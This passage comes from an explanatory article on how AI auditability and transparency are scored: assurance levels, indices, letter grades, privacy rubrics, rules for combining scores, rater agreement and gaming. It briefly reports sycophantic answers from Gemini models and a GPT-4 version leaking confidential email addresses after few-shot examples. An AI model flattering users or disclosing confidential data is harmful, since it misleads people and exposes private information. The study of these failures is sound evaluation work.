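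A high assurance level means the verdict is unlikely to be wrong, whether it is good or bad. The paper notes that an audit could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertises an "AAL-3 audit" without its result may show that it was willing to let auditors in, but it tells customers nothing else about its product.

### An index of what companies publish

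An index can compare many companies at once because it doesn't depend on their cooperation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates developers of *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators if it discloses the relevant information. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and its distribution and use. Some companies prepare a report for the researchers, who rely on published information for the others. Companies can contest their scores before publication.

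The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. In 2025, the 13 companies' scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Groups that scored above average included developers of open models, companies that mainly sell to other businesses, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that prepared their own reports also did better. They may be more open, but a company that writes its own report also knows where to find the information that earns points.

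Changes in the index may account for part of the fall from 58 to 40. The 2025 edition adds indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. It also rates companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies had kept an average of 58 and three newcomers had scored 20, the average would have dropped to about 49 without any company disclosing less. Measuring the change in openness would require applying the same indicators to the same companies in both years.

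A high score means that a company publishes a lot about its models. A company gets the same point for disclosing an alarming test result as for disclosing a reassuring one. The information doesn't have to be correct, because nobody goes to the company to check it. The score is still useful to an auditor, because a published claim gives them something definite to test, but it doesn't show how much access the company would give that auditor.

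### Letter grades from observable facts

VDE SPEC 90012, which the German engineering association VDE published in 2022, is a specification for giving AI systems letter grades like those on appliance energy labels. It covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Assessors can't observe a value directly, so the specification breaks each one down into criteria, the criteria into indicators (questions about the system), and the indicators into *observables* (possible answers). Each observable corresponds to a grade.

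For the X-ray network, an indicator under transparency might be whether the company has documented the origin of its training images. An invented set of observables could be:

| Grade | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| A | A record of the hospital, scanner and date for every image, open to customers |
| C | The same record, open only to the company's staff |
| E | A list of the hospitals, with nothing on individual images |
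| G | No documentation |

Two assessors are much more likely to agree on which of these descriptions fits than on whether the documentation is "good". The specification sets no minimum grades, so a hospital can require an A for reliability and accept a C for transparency.

An A means that the assessor has found the facts that the scale associates with best practice. The grade's usefulness depends on which facts the scale includes. A complete record of where images came from is easy to observe, but 900 of those images could still have the wrong diagnosis. A company that knows the table can also improve what the assessor observes without improving the underlying quality, for instance by giving customers access to a record that nobody keeps up to date.

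### A cap on what nobody can inspect

Companies often describe safeguards that outsiders cannot check. An assessor who believes them may give credit for safeguards that don't exist, while one who gives zero points treats an honest but secretive company as if it had no safeguards. To avoid both errors, *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) proposes a rubric for AI features in phone and computer operating systems that has four levels, from 0 to 3, and a separate label, "undetermined".

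Suppose the X-ray company says that its servers delete every hospital image after 24 hours. Under similar rules, an assessor could rate this as follows:

| Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, absent | The assessor finds that the servers have no means of deleting images |
| 1, nominal | The company promises to delete them |
| 2, feature-specific | Design documents or settings show where the servers store images and when they delete each copy |
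| 3, robust | Tests confirm that all copies disappear, including backups, and the company repeats the tests after updates |
| Undetermined | The assessor has no evidence either way |

If the company only asserts that it deletes the images and lets nobody inspect how, it scores at most 1, however good the system is. It scores 0 only if there is evidence that a safeguard is missing or that the company's description is false.

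The rubric has five areas, and each area gets the lowest rating among its important parts. One unresolved part makes the whole area undetermined. Chung and Badhe applied the rubric to four products, mostly using the makers' public documentation.

| Product | Access to data | Separation of contexts | Storage and deletion | Tools and outside connections | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models, a text model on the device | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
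| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Google's AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

Apple Private Cloud Compute and Microsoft Recall have identical ratings but treat data in opposite ways. Apple specifies that its servers don't keep a user's request. Recall regularly saves pictures of the user's screen, and scored 2 for storage because Microsoft documents what it saves and for how long. Someone who doesn't want a computer to keep pictures of their screen couldn't tell from that score that Recall does.

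No product scored a 3, because that score requires tests and the researchers ran none. An independent examination of Apple's cloud service covered only how Apple sets up the servers, so the researchers counted it as evidence for Apple's claims about that setup and not for how the AI service behaves.

Two people also rated the products separately, using an earlier version of the instructions, and agreed on 19 of 20 ratings. This is weak evidence that other assessors would agree, because all four products had the same rating in three of the five areas, and one assessor had designed the rubric while the other was a colleague. Both authors work for Google, which makes one of the products.

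A score of 3 means strong evidence that a safeguard works. A score of 1 can mean that the safeguard is weak, or that it is excellent but the company won't show it to anyone. This gives a careful company a reason to let assessors in, because it can't score above 1 otherwise. A company that knows a safeguard is missing will still prefer "undetermined" to 0, unless buyers treat the two alike.

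## How scores can be compared

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two X-ray networks, and a consultant gives network A an auditability score of 7 and network B a score of 6. It follows that A is more auditable only if:

- both scores concern the same claims;
- each number means the same thing for both networks;
- the raters were equally strict;
- they had the same kind of evidence about both networks;
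- the consultant had a good reason for the way they combined the separate scores into one number.

### The same claims and the same evidence

Two careful assessments can rank the same companies in opposite orders. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the documents in which twelve AI developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, giving Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The two rankings could both be right, because Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the commitments in the documents, while other assessments also count things like published safety research.

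Auditability has the same problem. Better procedures at the X-ray company would raise its auditability as Verma and colleagues define it, but not its scores in the matrix by Berghoff and colleagues.

Scores from different years are also comparable only if they cover the same claims. AI21 Labs scored 25 in the first Foundation Model Transparency Index and 66 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which used different indicators. The years are easier to compare on a single question, such as whether the company disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. It did in 2024 but not in 2025.

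Unequal evidence can make the more auditable product look worse. If the consultant had the weights of network A but only a brochure for network B, B may have scored lower only because the consultant had less evidence about it. One remedy is to report the evidence alongside the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a sample conclusion which states that the auditors had three weeks and could only send queries.

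### What the numbers mean

How scores can be compared depends on their type of scale. On a *nominal* scale, numbers are only labels, as when a company calls its customers hospital 1 and hospital 2. On an *ordinal* scale, numbers also show order. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also mean the same anywhere on the scale, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful, so a network that misses 80 pneumonia cases misses twice as many as one that misses 40.

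Auditability scores are usually ordinal. Nian and colleagues, for example, rate how well a log resists tampering. A log gets 0 if anyone can change it unnoticed, 1 if users can only add entries, 2 if hashes link the entries, and 3 if it also carries digital signatures that outsiders can check. Each level is better than the one before, but there is no reason to think the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.

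This makes averages unreliable. Suppose the two X-ray networks have these scores:

| | Traceability | Risk management | Performance | Security | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Network B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Network A has a higher average score than network B, 7 to 6. If the scale used "8" instead of "6" for the same description, B would have four 8s and lead by 8 to 7, even though the order of the levels and the assessments of both networks would be unchanged. The ordinal scores alone therefore can't show which network has the higher average.

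If one network scores at least as high as another in every cell, and higher in at least one, it stays ahead whatever numbers the levels have, and no weighting can reverse its lead. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI scored higher than Meta in all four areas, so it leads under any weighting. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind depends on the weights. Google DeepMind scored higher on treating risks (27% to 20%) and would lead overall, by 21.8% to 21.0%, if that area counted double.

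### Choosing a rule for combining scores

For networks A and B, the choice of rule decides which one wins, even with the original numbers.

| Rule | Network A | Network B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | A |
| Weighted sum, with half the weight on security | 5 | 6 | B |
| Minimum | 1 | 6 | B |
| Threshold of 5 in every cell | Fails | Passes | B |
| Threshold of 8 in every cell except security | Passes | Fails | A |

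**Mean.** A mean is defensible when the items are alike and a success on one can make up for a failure on another. If an auditor tries to trace twenty past flags and succeeds with fourteen, the score of 70% is a mean of ones and zeros with a clear meaning. The transparency index also counts yes-or-no answers, but they are less alike. A company gets one point for disclosing how much water its training used and another for naming the outsiders it hired to evaluate its model's risks.

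Missing evidence can also make a mean misleading. If a company scores 8 in three cells and the fourth is undetermined, leaving out the fourth gives a mean of 8, which rewards the company for withholding evidence. Counting it as 0 gives a mean of 6, which treats the unknown as a proven failure. Chung and Badhe therefore don't let assessors average undetermined ratings or turn them into zeros.

A weighted sum lets a gain on one property offset a loss on another. If security has three times the weight of traceability, one extra point for security can offset the loss of three points for traceability. This is defensible if the points measure real quantities and someone can justify the trade-off. For example, if each score were the probability that an audit would detect a false claim, and each weight were the harm that an undetected false claim would cause, the weighted sum would be the harm that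 the audit could be expected to prevent. Nobody has such probabilities for most cells, so in practice the weights usually express somebody's opinion about what matters.

The **minimum** score is a good summary when one weak part defeats the whole purpose. For example, an auditor who wants to recalculate a past flag needs the image, the version number and the archived weights, and can't do it if any of them is missing. The minimum doesn't depend on the distances between levels, but using it requires a 6 for security to be comparable with a 6 for traceability.

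Rating products by the lowest of many scores can make them all look the same. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, scored the security controls of five open-source AI projects from 0 to 3 and used the scores to calculate how feasible 54 known attack techniques would be. When they used the lowest score among all the controls relevant to each defence, all five projects got the worst possible total. Recalculating with several controls raised to the top level changed nothing, because other weak controls still determined the lowest score.

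The researchers' main rule takes the lowest score among indispensable controls and the highest among controls that can replace each other. For the X-ray network, the version number and the weights are both indispensable, while the company's and the hospital's copies of an image can replace each other. Under this rule, the projects' totals differed, and all five improved when the researchers raised the controls.

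A similar rule uses the worst test result as the score. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) applies it to published tests of whether a version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses it had been given in confidence. The model never revealed them in the basic test, but it did in 51% of trials after seeing one example of a model revealing an address, and in 84% after three examples. The average, 45%, does not show that the protection held only against the simplest attempt. The taxonomy gives the model the worst grade, E, and notes that the problem is systemic.

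When a grade is based on the worst test result, more tests can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so a company with diligent auditors may get a lower grade than one with lazy auditors. Two such grades are comparable only if the auditors ran equally demanding tests.

Nian and colleagues call an AI agent's run auditable only if it meets a separate threshold on each of seven measures. The thresholds depend on how people use the agent. The measures include the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and a 0-to-3 rating for resistance to tampering. This rule needs the fewest assumptions about the scales, because nobody has to compare a percentage with a rating or say how far apart two rating levels are.

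Thresholds suit a hospital that needs certain claims checked before it buys. They don't rank the products that pass, and a product that barely fails gets the same result as one that fails badly. As the last two rows of the table show, whoever sets the thresholds can decide which product wins. The hospital should therefore set them before it sees any scores, and derive each one from a claim it needs to check.

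No rule can turn scores for the parts of a product into a verdict on the whole. According to Davis and colleagues, aerospace auditors look for system faults by testing the complete system. The X-ray company's language model and booking agent could each score 9 and still fail when used together.

### Whether raters agree

If another consultant would have given network A a 5, the comparison depends on who did the scoring. The simplest check is to have two people score the same cells independently and count the matches. But some matches happen by chance, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

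κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters agree on 14 of 20 cells, or 70%, and would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. *CUAAudit* (2026) explains that 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and that the maximum is 1.

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each score. If both raters call half the cells auditable, they would agree on about half of all cells by tossing a coin. If both call 90% of the cells auditable, chance agreement is 82%, and matching on 18 of 20 cells gives a kappa of only 0.44. For the same reason, the 19 matches out of 20 for the rubric by Chung and Badhe are weak evidence.

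A *weighted* kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters judged seven ways of governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and were one point apart on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, and 0.63 and 0.74 with two common types of weights. One more match would have raised the highest figure to 0.87. A report that gives only "kappa 0.74" therefore leaves out the type of weights and the number of items rated, which readers need to interpret the figure.

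Raters agree fairly well on yes-or-no questions about documents. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers independently made 1,000 such judgements and agreed on 85.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. In the 2025 edition, agreement was 89.4% across 1,300 judgements.

Graded scores are harder to compare because raters often disagree on them. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), people judged whether answers from Google's Gemini models were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered the user or gave in too easily. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.58 for yes or no, but only 0.21 for a score from 1 to 5. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 add-ons for medical research agents and agreed on the category for only 28, with a weighted kappa of 0.27. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by as much as 50.6, so a five-point gap between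 two products scored by different experts would mean very little.

The two assessors in the study by Huang and colleagues gave the same score to 18 of 30 security controls, and all but one of the other scores were one level apart. Kappa was 0.41 without weights and 0.73 with the more generous weighting. The assessors tended to disagree when a project's documents described a control but no file showed that the project enforced it. The one two-level difference was in vulnerability scanning, where one assessor gave KServe 0 and vLLM 2, while the other gave them 2 and 1, so they disagreed about which project was better. The researchers also proved that their software handles every combination of scores consistently, but the assessors' disagreements still affect the result.

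People may agree on a ranking even if they give different scores. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters agreed more on how to rank simulated consultations than on what scores to give them. A hospital should therefore ask the same raters to score both networks, so that a strict rater lowers both scores.

AI models can also act as raters. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used three models to score other models' behaviour. Their agreement was 0.63 to 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so high agreement between them is less reassuring than high agreement between independent people.

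None of these studies measured agreement on auditability as the Certification Readiness Matrix defines it. Berghoff and colleagues published no agreement figures, and there appear to be none for Fraunhofer's catalogue or the AI Assurance Levels. Stelling and colleagues had other researchers review the first scorer's results. This catches errors, but reviewers who can see the first score aren't rating independently. McCormack and Bendechache found little research on scoring auditability.

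### Whether a score predicts what an audit finds

Raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. If they all gave one point per 50 pages of documentation, kappa would be 1, but the score would hardly show whether an auditor could settle a claim. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) makes the same point about an AI model that audits websites for repetition, since the same model with the same instructions can make the same mistake every time.

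An auditability score is *valid* to the extent that it predicts how well real audits go. Researchers could test this by scoring 40 products, then having auditors who don't know the scores look for planted faults. If the auditors reached the right verdict on 80% of the high-scoring products and 40% of the others, the score would be useful. It doesn't need to predict whether products pass, because a bad product can be easy to audit.

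There appears to be no such study for any of the schemes. Huang and colleagues come closest to testing a score against real changes. They copied two of the projects and added files to the copies that automatically list the software's components and scan its code for weaknesses. The scores for these controls rose, and in each project one of the 54 attack techniques moved to the lowest level of feasibility. The score therefore responds to real engineering work, but the researchers didn't try the attacks, so it's unclear whether the work made them harder.

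### Paperwork written for the score

Once buyers or regulators use a score, companies have a reason to raise it as cheaply as possible. The X-ray company could pay a consultant to write 300 pages of procedures and get a higher score for risk management, while its head of development still waives the second reading of diagnoses. The product could even get worse if the staff who should reread images spend their time filling in forms.

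Scores based on promises are particularly easy to raise. Stelling and colleagues score each framework as if the developer follows it, so a developer gets the same score whether or not it keeps its promises. They report that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A developer could also get credit for defining a danger threshold so high that no model ever reaches it. Californian law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The fines make it riskier to break promises, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

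An assessor can make this kind of gaming harder by choosing samples only after the company has handed over its records, and by comparing them with evidence the company doesn't control, such as a hospital's image archive. Scoring the outcome itself also helps. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the transparency index. Some may have done so only for the points, but the information still became public, which was the purpose of the index.

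### What rough scores are good for

Defenders of such scores can reply that the scores never needed this much precision. Berghoff and colleagues, for example, meant their matrix to guide research. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose seven criteria and 21 indicators, partly to show developers where they could improve. Stelling and colleagues add that once one company makes a specific commitment, others can't easily call it impractical.

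This reply is convincing when the scores are used to find gaps. None of the twelve developers scored above 10% for a process to discover unknown kinds of risk, and no choice of weights would change that. Similarly, if nobody can rule out new attacks on the X-ray network, it hardly matters whether the cell contains a 2 or a 3. But a low score alone doesn't show where research money would do the most good, because the problem may be too hard to solve soon.

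The reply doesn't justify rankings based on small differences in total scores, or the assumption that one company can combine the best practices of several. A company that matched the best developer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, but nobody has shown that one company can do all of this at once. For most purposes, it would be better to publish the separate scores with the reasons for each and leave out the total.

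Converting a score from one scheme into another wouldn't work either, because the schemes score different things:

| Scheme | Object scored | Evidence | Scale | Combination rule | Known reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification Readiness Matrix (Berghoff and colleagues) | Available audit methods | Ten talks and the authors' experience | 0 to 10 | Highest score in each cell | No figures published |
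| Fraunhofer's catalogue | How a product deals with its risks | Mostly documents, some tests | Criteria met or not met | Assessor's judgement | No figures known |
| AI Assurance Levels (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | Thoroughness of an audit | The audit's access, duration and methods | Four levels | Several conditions for each level | No figures known |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | What a company discloses | Public information and company reports | 100 yes-or-no indicators | Count | 89.4% agreement |
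| VDE SPEC 90012 | A product's qualities, such as fairness | Observable facts | Letter grades | Separate grade for each quality | No figures known |
| Framework scores (Stelling and colleagues) | Commitments on catastrophic risk | Published frameworks | 0% to 100%, in seven steps | Weighted average, with some maxima | No agreement figure |
| Privacy rubric (Chung and Badhe) | Safeguards of AI features in operating systems | Mostly public documentation | 0 to 3, or undetermined | Lowest rating | 19 of 20 matched, but with too little variation to judge |
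| Agent auditability (Nian and colleagues) | Records of an agent's run | Logs | Seven measures | Every threshold met | No figures known |
| Eticas grades (Galdon Clavell and colleagues) | A system's behaviour | Test results | A to E | Worst result, with a note on how widespread the problem is | No figures known |
| Security framework (Huang and colleagues) | Security controls of a software project | Files in the project | 0 to 3 | Lowest indispensable control, highest substitute | Kappa 0.41 unweighted, 0.58 or 0.73 weighted |
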